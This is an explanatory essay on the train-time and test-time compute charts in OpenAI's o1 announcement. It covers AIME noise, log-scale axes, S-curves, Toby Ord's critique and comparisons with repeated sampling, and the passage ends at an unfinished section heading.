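# The compute charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement and what they show

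## What did OpenAI publish, and what do the two charts plot?

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out long working before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two small charts that plot o1's accuracy on a school mathematics competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against compute, the amount of calculation used. One chart shows the compute used to train the model, and the other shows the compute used to answer the questions. Accuracy rises with compute in both charts, and neither horizontal axis has numbers.

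Some readers took those few dots as the start of a new way to improve AI, and others as a sign that each further gain requires many times more compute than the last. Both interpretations depend on exactly what OpenAI plotted, and understanding that requires a little background on how language models work.

### Language models and where their compute goes

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, works with about 50,000 distinct tokens, and GPT-4, from 2023, with about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Each token requires another run, so a long answer takes more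 compute than a short one.

Developers build such a program in stages. In pre-training, they feed it a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. For several years, developers improved models mainly by scaling up this stage. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 multiplied pre-training compute by about a hundred. Then the growth ran into difficulties. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, a January 2025 essay for the research group Forethought, Ord observed that models much larger than GPT-4 had not yet appeared, and that developers had begun to use more compute to run their models instead. He compared the two strategies to getting better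 work from employees by giving them more years of training or more time for each task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Competition mathematics suits this method because a program can check a final number against an answer key. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes "reasoning" models such as o1 as going through an extra RL phase of this sort. OpenAI has said little about its algorithm beyond calling it large-scale and data-efficient.

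For o1, that extra phase works on the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo gave an early example in a talk that the company hosted on 3 October 2024, which shared the announcement's title, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. In 2021 he asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold in a day if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. With an added instruction to think about the problem, the same model worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the correct total of 322. It did this without further training, by writing more tokens before its answer.

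Prompting of this kind helped only a little, because the models of the time could not keep up a useful line of reasoning for long, even with extra time. Ahmed El-Kishky, another of the speakers, presented RL as the solution. He said a model trained this way writes longer chains of thought, goes back to correct mistakes, and drops an approach that is not working. Once a model can benefit from a longer chain, it makes sense to use more compute when it answers, which is usually called test-time compute or inference compute. A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute with every question.

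### The announcement of 12 September 2024

On the same day, OpenAI released an early version of the model, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users and a group of trusted software developers. The charts are about o1 itself, which OpenAI did not release until 5 December. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, later added that date to its first review, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For those twelve weeks, nobody outside OpenAI could have tried to reproduce either chart with the model it describes.

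Most of the post reports test results. OpenAI placed o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and above a group of recruited PhD holders on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The claim about compute takes up two sentences near the top. OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)" and with more time spent thinking, which it called test-time compute. It added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, and that it was still investigating them.

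That last remark is the biggest promise in the post, but OpenAI gave nothing to support it and named no constraints on either side of the comparison. Three weeks later, in OpenAI's talk, El-Kishky still described the constraints on test-time compute as "not fully understood or mapped out yet". He also likened the gains from RL to the familiar gains from enlarging pre-training, and said that test-time compute could be a completely new paradigm to scale. So from the start the company made two claims, which are easy to confuse. One was that developers could scale up RL as another stage of training, and the other was that they could scale up thinking time after training.

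### The two charts

The charts sit side by side under one caption, "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". They share a vertical axis labelled pass@1 accuracy, which is the share of problems the model solves when it gives one answer to each, with no second tries and no voting among several answers. The horizontal axes show compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps to the right multiply the compute by equal factors.

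The left-hand chart is titled "o1 AIME accuracy during training", and its horizontal axis is train-time compute. Each dot seems to show the model at a successive point in its RL training, though OpenAI did not say so explicitly. OpenAI's text puts "train-time compute" in brackets right after "reinforcement learning", which suggests that the axis excludes pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* interprets the axis of a later OpenAI chart similarly.

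The right-hand chart, "o1 AIME accuracy at test time", has test-time compute on the horizontal axis. Each dot presumably shows o1 with a different amount of thinking allowed. Both charts have few dots, and the research organisation Epoch AI cautioned in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that any slope taken from them relies on "a small number of data points".

OpenAI published no table of the plotted values, so the figures people cite are estimates read by eye from the charts. The most widely discussed are Ord's. He reads a rise from about 33% to 66% on the training chart and from roughly 20% to 80% on the test-time chart. He takes each horizontal axis to span almost exactly a hundredfold increase. On those readings, the training curve is about half as steep as the test-time curve.

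Ord first stated the hundredfold range in October 2025, in the web version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which shows only the original charts, with no numbers on their compute axes. The preprint that followed in November reproduces a second version, published by OpenAI in 2025, that has labels and major tick marks, and Ord reports that its numbers confirm the range. His citation gives the company and the year but no title. The likely source is OpenAI's February 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, about the programming skills of o1 and its successor o3. According to its caption, one chart in the paper shows that additional RL training and additional test-time compute improve results in competitive mathematics. The paper uses the term "reinforcement learning (RL) compute" where the announcement had "train-time compute".

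The numbers on the later version give compute as multiples of some starting amount. They show the ratio between the two ends of an axis, but not the size of the starting amount or how much compute any dot on either chart represents.

### The scores in the text

Besides the charts, the announcement gives AIME scores in its text and in an appendix. The exam has two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers, and OpenAI used the 2024 papers. According to the text, GPT-4o, the company's main model before o1, solved 12% of the problems on average, or 1.8 out of 15, while o1 solved 74% with a single answer per problem.

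o1 got two higher scores when OpenAI drew many answers to each problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, a method OpenAI calls consensus. With 1,000 answers ranked by a learned scoring function, a separate program trained to rate answers, it reached 93%, or 13.9 out of 15. The headline that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States is based on the 93% score, although a student takes each exam only once. The appendix has the following figures for the same exam.

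| Model | One answer per problem (pass@1) | Commonest of 64 answers (consensus@64) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The two sets of numbers agree for o1 but not for GPT-4o, whose 12% in the text matches neither 9.3% nor 13.4%. OpenAI does not explain this small difference, but it affects how large the improvement looks. o1 solved about six times as many problems as GPT-4o according to the text, and eight times as many according to the pass@1 column.

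The charts plot pass@1, so they should be compared with o1's 74.4% in the table. OpenAI says it used o1's maximal test-time compute setting for its results unless it specified otherwise. On Ord's readings, the test-time chart tops out near 80%, about six points above that score, and the training chart near 66%, about eight points below it. Neither end point obviously corresponds to the o1 in the table, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how they relate to it.

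### What the charts leave out

The first gap readers noticed was the lack of numbers on the horizontal axes. The charts also do not give a unit for compute, which can mean operations performed, tokens written or money spent. The day after the launch, ARC Prize pointed out that OpenAI had shared no figures on efficiency. In his essay for Forethought, Ord attributed the missing numbers to secrecy and said their absence made it hard to know whether o1 does better than brute force.

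OpenAI also did not explain how it varied the thinking time. A developer can cut the chain of thought off at a fixed length and force an answer, train the model to follow an effort setting, or let it run and sort the answers by length afterwards. These methods may give different curves. Sorting by length, for example, would mix the effect of thinking time with that of difficulty, because a model tends to write more on problems that are hard for it. Users of o1-preview could not test this because, as ARC Prize complained, OpenAI had fixed one point on the scale of thinking time and hidden the choice from developers. ARC Prize concluded that when a system can use a variable amount of compute, a single score is of little use unless the compute is reported with it.

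The same gap affects the training chart, though less obviously. Each dot depends on how long the model was allowed to think, which the announcement does not state. If OpenAI held that limit fixed, the chart isolates the effect of training. If it let the model write without a limit at each stage, test-time compute may have risen along with train-time compute, because RL tends to make models write more. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), a paper on a mathematics model, reports that RL training substantially increased the average length of the model's responses on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. A rise on the training chart could therefore include some of the effect that the test-time chart is meant to show.

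The announcement reports o1's scores on dozens of tests, but it plots accuracy against compute only for the AIME, and the chart titles don't include the year of the exam papers OpenAI used. When an audience member at OpenAI's talk asked which reasoning tasks gain from more inference compute, a speaker answered that all of them do. The speaker added that the company had shown the trend on mathematics and saw the same in most reasoning tasks, then corrected "most" to "all", but showed no curves for the other tasks. In November 2025, Ord still knew of no RL-training curve from OpenAI for any benchmark other than the AIME, though by then the company had published charts of accuracy against thinking time for several others.

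The dots also have no error bars, and OpenAI did not state how many answers per problem each one averages. These omissions matter more than they would on a large test because the AIME is very small.

### How coarse the AIME is

A year's two papers contain 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The standard error of a single run, the usual measure of how far its score is likely to stray by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of problems the model solves on average and *n* is the number of problems. With *p* at one half and *n* at 30, this is 9.1 points, so a model that averages 50% will fairly often score 40% or 60%. For a model that averages 20% or 80%, the standard error is still 7.3 points.

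That figure depends on two kinds of chance. The same model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and these 30 problems may happen to suit it or not. Repeating the test reduces only the first kind. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, averaging 16 answers per problem would cut the error from 9.1 points to 2.3. But a model that always solved the same 15 problems and never the other 15 would score exactly 50% on every run, and its developers still wouldn't know how it would do on next year's exam.

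OpenAI evidently averaged several runs for its table, because no whole number of problems out of 30 gives 74.4% (22 would be 73.3% and 23 would be 76.7%). It probably did the same for the charts, since dots that each carried nine points of independent noise would be unlikely to line up as smoothly as OpenAI claims in the caption. Averaging is now common with this exam. For example, the evaluation of *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* used 32 answers to each question.

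The remaining factor is luck in which exam was used, and a later experiment gives a sense of its size. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a small open model, Qwen3-4B, before and after RL on four years of AIME papers, with 16 answers per problem. After RL, the model solved 23.1% of the problems on the 2024 papers and 15.2% on the 2022 papers. The gain from RL varied proportionally more, from 5.4 points on the 2023 papers to 13.1 on the 2025 papers. The comparison with o1 is only rough, because Qwen3-4B is far weaker and scores near the bottom of the scale have less room to vary than scores in the middle. Still, a training chart drawn from the 2025 papers alone would have shown more than twice the rise of one drawn from the 2023 papers.

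This affects some conclusions from the o1 charts more than others. Ord's readings imply rises of about 10 problems out of 30 on the training chart and 18 on the test-time chart. Chance does not produce rises that large along a whole row of dots, especially if every dot uses the same problems, as seems likely, because an easy or hard set of problems would then shift all the dots in much the same direction. The relative steepness of the two curves is less certain. The training chart rises 33 points and the test-time chart 60, a ratio of 0.55. Solving two more problems at the top of the training chart would raise that ratio to 0.66, and solving two fewer would lower it to 0.44.

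## What does a logarithmic compute axis show, and what does it make hard to see?

Because OpenAI's charts use a logarithmic compute axis, the slope of a line shows the accuracy gained each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, rather than the accuracy gained per extra unit of compute as on an ordinary chart. This slope can be measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. By Ord's readings, accuracy on the test-time chart rises 60 points over a hundredfold increase, or 30 points per tenfold. On the training chart, it rises 33 points over the same range, or 16.5 points per tenfold.

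### What a straight line implies about cost

If the dots lie on a straight line, accuracy follows the formula

accuracy = *a* + *b*·log₁₀(compute)

log₁₀ is the base-ten logarithm, which is 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. The constant *a* is the accuracy at one unit of compute, and *b* is the change in accuracy, in points, for each tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a developer raises compute from *C*₁ to *C*₂ and accuracy goes up by *d* points. Subtracting the formula at *C*₁ from the formula at *C*₂ removes *a* and leaves *d* = *b*·log₁₀(*C*₂/*C*₁). Solving for the compute gives

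*C*₂/*C*₁ = 10^(*d*/*b*)

When scores form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, a given gain in points multiplies compute by the same factor wherever on the line the model starts. At 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, ten more points take 10^(10/30), or about 2.15, times the compute, and doubling the compute adds about nine points. At the training chart's 16.5 points per tenfold increase, ten more points take about four times the compute.

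The gain from one extra unit of compute is the derivative of the formula, *b*/(*C*·ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3, so it falls in proportion to 1/*C*. If the compute behind the 20% score is set at 1, as in the table, the gain on the test-time chart is about 13/*C*. An extra unit therefore adds about 13 points at the left-hand end and 0.13 points at the right-hand end, where the model already uses a hundred times as much compute. The table shows the calculation in steps of ten points and assumes a straight line between Ord's two end points.

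| Accuracy | Compute | Extra compute for the last ten points | Points gained per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | – | – |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 22 | 12 | 0.87 |
| 70% | 46 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 100 | 54 | 0.19 |

More than half of the compute at the 80% score goes on the last ten points.

On an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, running from 0 to 100 units, the same line would climb from 20% to 50% accuracy within the first centimetre. It would pass 60% a little after two centimetres and 70% before five, but would reach 80% only at the right edge. The evenly spaced dots on OpenAI's chart would crowd together at the left edge.

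An ordinary axis can mislead readers too. A logarithm never levels off, but on this axis the curve seems to flatten towards the right, as if the method had stopped working. Where it seems to flatten depends on where the axis ends. If the axis ended at 10 units, the curve would look nearly flat by the time it reached 50%. On the axis that runs to 100, the stretch just after 50% still looks steep, because the next centimetre adds nine points.

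### Why the line cannot stay straight

Scores must stay between 0% and 100%, but the test-time line, if extended, would reach 0% at about a fifth of a unit and 100% at about 460 units. The true curve must therefore bend at both ends, forming an S-curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Ord takes the dots on both charts to be the central part of such a curve. In his log-x essay for Forethought, he says the stretch from about 20% to 80% typically looks quite straight, and he still considers "logarithmic returns" a fair summary because most of the gains happen there.

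The S-curve is a standard assumption in this field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty. It assumes that a score rises roughly linearly with capability unless the test is far too easy or far too hard, and an S-curve is a smooth version of that shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves during RL, plotted against the logarithm of compute. The fits start only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because including earlier training made them less stable.

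The simplest S-curve becomes a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds. If a model solves a share *p* of problems, its odds of solving a problem are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on this scale can continue indefinitely without predicting a score below 0% or above 100%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses this conversion because earlier studies had found an S-curve when they plotted error rates against the logarithm of training compute. On the log-odds scale, that S-curve becomes approximately a straight line.

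On the test-time chart, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 4 at the left to 4 to 1 at the right. This is a sixteenfold rise over a hundredfold increase in compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by four. An S-curve with this property and the straight line both pass through 50% at 10 units, and between 20% and 80% they never differ by more than 1.7 points. That gap is about half an AIME problem, too small to detect with the exam.

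Beyond the last dot, the straight line and the S-curve separate quickly. The straight line reaches 90% at about 215 units and the S-curve at about 385. At 1,000 units the straight line gives an impossible 110% and the S-curve gives 94%. Another tenfold increase in compute brings the S-curve to 98.5%. The S-curve's gain from each tenfold increase shrinks from 30 points to 14 and then to 4, although the odds quadruple each time.

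Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the ceiling. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of nine points, but in log-odds it is about as large as going from 23% to 77%. In the text of OpenAI's announcement, o1's three AIME scores are 74%, 83% and 93%. The steps between them are almost equal in points, at 9 and 10, but in log-odds the second step (1.0) is nearly twice as large as the first (0.5).

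The log-odds scale has its own weakness, because it assumes that the ceiling is 100%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave models of different sizes varying amounts of help with test problems and used the smaller models' scores to predict those of the larger ones. It fitted S-curves with an upper limit that can be below 100% and a lower limit where accuracy can stay until a model is large enough to make progress. If o1's accuracy levelled off at 85% however long it thought, the calculation above would overstate the benefit of more compute. The highest dot on the test-time chart is near 80%, too low to show where the ceiling is.

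### Logarithmic axes on the vertical and on the horizontal

Logarithmic axes are most familiar on the vertical side of a chart, as in plots of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The version in Ord's essay for Forethought runs from about 1970 to 2020 and from 1,000 to 50 billion transistors. A straight line on it means that the count multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. On an ordinary vertical axis, a chip with 50 million transistors would sit a thousandth of the way up, and the early decades would look like a line along the bottom. The logarithmic axis makes very fast growth look modest.

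When the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that accuracy gains the same number of points each time compute grows by a fixed factor. Growth that would flatten out on an ordinary chart therefore looks steady. Ord proposed the name "log-x chart" for this type because the technical terms, linear-log and log-linear, are easy to mix up.

### The case that the charts mislead

Ord made his criticism in two essays in January 2025. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he says the "nice straight lines" on OpenAI's charts show very serious diminishing returns, because a steady rise in accuracy requires exponentially more compute. When linear gains require exponentially more resources, computer scientists usually take it as a sign that the problem, or at least the current approach, is intractable. The log-x essay, published eight days later, focuses more on presentation.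 He argues that the straight line makes the scaling look more impressive than it is, and says he has seen many people get excited because they misread such charts.

His example of a chart that gets misread shows results for o3, o1's successor, on ARC Prize's visual puzzles. The o3 dots sit much higher than the o1 dots and only somewhat further right, but in the most extreme comparison that rightward gap represents more than 1,000 times the compute. Some online commenters were harsher, complaining that OpenAI's curves showed a massive plateau once redrawn on an ordinary axis. They wondered whether researchers who draw such charts mean to mislead or don't understand their own axes.

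The complaint about a plateau is mistaken because, on the straight-line reading, the last tenfold increase in compute brought as many points as the first. The worry about readers does have experimental support, mostly from research on charts of the COVID-19 pandemic. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 US residents saw the country's death toll on either a logarithmic or an ordinary vertical axis, and were asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. The regression results imply that about 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with about 84% of the other group.

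*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap among 95 students in Vilnius. The students saw graphs of invented case counts and were asked for the value of a point halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis that point is at about 300, but many students answered 500. The right value was chosen by 42% of them, against 86% of those who saw an ordinary axis. Results did not differ significantly between computer science and foreign language students. Professionals have trouble too. In a survey of US ecologists by Menge and colleagues, cited in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs.

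Participants in both pandemic experiments also made predictions, but the results conflict. Romano and colleagues found that the logarithmic axis made forecasts worse. In the Vilnius study, 96% of students using the logarithmic axis correctly predicted which of two countries a third would come to resemble, compared with 60% using the ordinary one. Romano and colleagues also mention a Canadian study in which the choice of axis had no effect on respondents.

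None of these experiments used a chart like OpenAI's, where only the horizontal axis is logarithmic and that axis has no numbers. Still, the most common mistake in them was to treat equal distances along a logarithmic axis as equal amounts. In the test-time chart, the left half goes from 1 unit of compute to 10 and the right half from 10 to 100, so the right half adds ten times as much compute. A reader who made this mistake would think both halves added the same amount.

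### The case for the charts

OpenAI labelled both horizontal axes "log scale", which is the simplest defence of the charts. Its caption, that performance "smoothly improves" with compute, is also true of a logarithmic curve. Plenty of readers understood the label, including people enthusiastic about o1. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post that presents o1 and o3 as the likely start of a new scaling paradigm, accurately describes o1's accuracy as rising "at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute".

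A logarithmic axis also has a practical use. When data cover a hundredfold range, an ordinary axis squeezes the first half of the rise into a tenth of the width. AI researchers were already used to log-x charts before o1, though Ord may be right that they are rare in science and technology as a whole. *CS-Bench* (2024), a test of computer science knowledge published three months before OpenAI's announcement, plotted scores against the logarithm of model size. It sought a formula in which the score rises roughly linearly as size grows exponentially, fitted it to Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used it to predict the score of one with 110 billion. The brute-force study that Ord compares with o1, from July 2024, also used log-x charts.

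A logarithmic axis also suits the way AI companies spend. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If the compute a developer could afford for each question grew at that rate, a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase would bring about 18 points a year until the S-curve flattened. Equal distances along the axis would then represent roughly equal periods of time. Ord accepts the general point, writing that AI progress is impressive as a function of time even if it isn't as a function of resources.

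OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The line comes from his essay *Three Observations*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 9 February 2025. The resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. Altman presents this relationship as good news because the gains are continuous and predictable. He also claims that the social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

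So Ord and Altman agree about the mathematics but differ over whether the gains are worth the rising cost. Even there, they are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord allows that value may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. He also explains that people who knew about the poor returns still invested because a large company could afford costs thousands of times higher and the possible benefits were vast.

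There is little evidence that value grows that fast. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a commenter, Ben West, raised the question by pointing to an OpenAI post that graphed its compute and revenue side by side, with both roughly tripling each year. Ord replied that he believed the numbers but doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. He thought revenue more likely determined how much compute the company could afford, and he did not expect that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. The o1 charts cannot help here, because nobody knows what a point of AIME accuracy is worth.

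### The axis and the missing numbers

Critics often object to both the logarithmic axis and the lack of numbers on it. The logarithmic axis is weak evidence of deception, because OpenAI labelled it, researchers already used such charts, and a linear axis would have squeezed half of the rise into a corner. Critics can fairly say that the axis was hard to interpret, though. OpenAI was addressing the general public as well as researchers, and the experiments suggest that many people in such an audience cannot work out a rate from a logarithmic axis. OpenAI could have solved this by adding one sentence, for example that each ten points of accuracy took about twice as much thinking. Altman's remark about logarithms came five months later, in an essay that doesn't mention the charts.

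The complaint about the missing numbers is stronger, because without them readers can't easily work out the slope. If the test-time axis had covered only a tenfold range, the chart would have looked the same, but the slope would have been 60 points per tenfold increase in compute, and ten more points would have taken about 1.5 times the compute. Over a 10,000-fold range, the slope would have been 15 points per tenfold increase, and ten more points would have taken about 4.6 times the compute. Ord presumably inferred the hundredfold range from the spacing of the small tick marks, but few casual readers would try that.

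OpenAI may have withheld absolute amounts of compute to protect commercial secrets, since they could reveal the size and cost of its models. Multiples such as 1, 10 and 100 reveal neither, so secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI left them out at the launch but printed them on the 2025 version.

Even with multiples on the axis, a single curve has nothing beside it for comparison. In his log-x essay for Forethought, Ord asks developers to plot a new model over a range of compute that overlaps with the old one, next to the results of brute force and of people. A new method can improve on an old one in three ways on such a chart:

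- It can move the whole curve to the left, which makes every score cheaper by the same factor. On a line of 30 points per tenfold, a model that needs a third of the compute scores about 14 points higher at any given budget. Ord doesn't regard this as great progress when costs rise exponentially.
- It can make the curve steeper. At double the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take ten times the compute instead of a hundred. Ord's comparison is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice and which halves the exponent in its costs.
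- It can raise the ceiling, for example from 40% of the problems to 80%.

Ord's example of a good chart comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The chart plots scores on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed, and the line for human experts climbs more steeply than the lines for the AI models. OpenAI's test-time chart has only one curve, for one model, so it doesn't show whether o1 improved on earlier methods in any of these ways.

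## Does o1's test-time curve differ from repeated guessing?

An obvious comparison for o1's test-time curve is repeated sampling, in which a program asks an ordinary model the same question many times and chooses among the answers. It needs no new training, and its results also tend to form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. If o1's line is of the same kind, the test-time chart is weaker evidence of a new way to scale AI than it looks.

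ARC Prize raised this objection the day after the launch. It argued that a search's accuracy will rise with the logarithm of compute as long as an outside checker can recognise the right answer, and that brute force gives similar curves. This is because there are *x*ⁿ possible programs with *n* steps if each step can be any of *x* instructions, so a search that goes one step further has to try *x* times as many.

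Ord made a similar argument in his January 2025 log-x essay for Forethought. He called exponentially rising compute the "characteristic signature of brute force", though he acknowledged that some refined methods also need exponentially more compute. He guessed that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop it. But he thought the published data gave little evidence either way.

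### What repeated sampling can do

ARC Prize's example was a result on its visual puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI, by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 2,048 Python programs per puzzle, ran each one on the example pairs and used the results to pick his answers. He scored 43% on 100 unpublished puzzles. When ARC Prize asked models for a direct answer, GPT-4o scored 5% on the same puzzles and o1-preview scored 18%. Greenblatt also plotted accuracy against the number of programs, and ARC Prize described the relationship as identical to the one on OpenAI's chart.

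Greenblatt's curve is straight like o1's, but the slopes differ. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. That is about 49,000 times as many as it takes to reach 43%, a gain of 9 points per tenfold increase, compared with 30 for o1 on the AIME. The tests are too different for this comparison to settle the question. Greenblatt also went beyond repeated sampling by having GPT-4o debug the most promising failures.

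Ord based his comparison on a more systematic study by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's answers is right. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets:

- 128 school-level word problems from GSM8K
- 128 harder mathematics problems from a benchmark called MATH
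- 130 mathematics problems from MiniF2F, written in a formal language so that a program can check the proofs
- programming contest problems from CodeContests, which come with test cases

In a fifth experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Each attempt was a long exchange with coding tools, so the researchers stopped at 250 per bug to limit the cost. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

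Very weak models gained too. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. But repeated guessing cannot help a model that lacks the needed ability entirely. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

On a logarithmic axis, most of these curves are S-curves with a long, nearly straight middle. Within a family of models, the curves have similar slopes and differ mainly in horizontal position. A stronger model in the family therefore needs fewer attempts to reach any given coverage, by a roughly constant factor. Ord looks for three kinds of improvement on a log-x chart, and this leftward shift impresses him least.

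"Guessing" is a slightly misleading word for what these models do. The researchers read 105 chains of thought that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a correct answer on GSM8K, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. The model sometimes reasons its way to the answer, and more attempts give it more chances to do so.

### Why the line appears

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

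1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is one in ten, this chance is 10% after one attempt, 65% after ten and more than 99.99% after a hundred. If *p* is one in a thousand, it is only 63% after a thousand attempts. As a rule of thumb, a model becomes likely to solve a problem once *k* reaches about 1/*p*.

Coverage is the average of this chance over all the problems in a benchmark, so its curve depends on how *p* varies between them. Suppose the values of *p* are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1/1,000 to 1, so that a third of the problems fall in each tenfold range. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds about 33 percentage points to coverage, because roughly another third of the problems become likely to be solved. The exact averages are slightly less regular, because the model sometimes solves hard problems early and easy ones late.

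| Attempts per problem | Coverage | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | – |
| 10 | 42.3% | 27.8 points |
| 100 | 73.7% | 31.4 points |
| 1,000 | 96.8% | 23.1 points |

Coverage rises 59 points from 1 attempt to 100. On Ord's readings, o1's accuracy rises 60 points over a hundredfold increase in thinking. So repeated guessing with a perfect checker can produce almost the same slope as o1's.

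The slope here depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If the values of *p* covered six powers of ten instead of three, each tenfold increase would add at most 17 points, and if they covered two, it could add up to 50. A steep line can therefore mean that a method is good, or that the problems are of similar difficulty for that model.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, formally analyze what happens as coverage gets closer to 100%. Brown and colleagues had fitted coverage with a formula in which its negative logarithm shrinks as a power of *k*. When coverage is high, that quantity nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so the formula implies that this share falls as *k*^(−*b*) for some constant *b*. This looks odd at first because the formula for a single problem gives an exponential fall, which is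 much faster.

The hardest problems explain the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it appears if the density of problems with success rate *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) as *p* approaches zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. Each problem's failure rate still falls exponentially, but enough harder problems always remain to slow the average. For example, if *p* is spread evenly on a linear scale from 0 to 1, *b* is 1 and coverage after *k* attempts is 1 − 1/(*k* + 1), or 50%, 91% and 99% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The average failure rate then follows a power law, but coverage is not a straight line on a log-x chart.

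The three-decade example, by contrast, gives a fairly straight line in the middle but no power law at the top, because no problem has a success rate below 1/1,000. After 10,000 attempts, fewer than one problem in a million would remain unsolved. A benchmark can therefore have a straight middle without a power-law top, or the reverse.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their account against the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems while the average followed a power law. They suggest that benchmarks would have the required spread because designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to publish striking patterns.

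A straight line could also arise from thinking, without any guessing. Suppose o1 always solves each problem once it has written a certain number of tokens for that problem, and never before. If these token counts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. So the line by itself suggests that the problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show how the model solves them.

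### One answer and no checker

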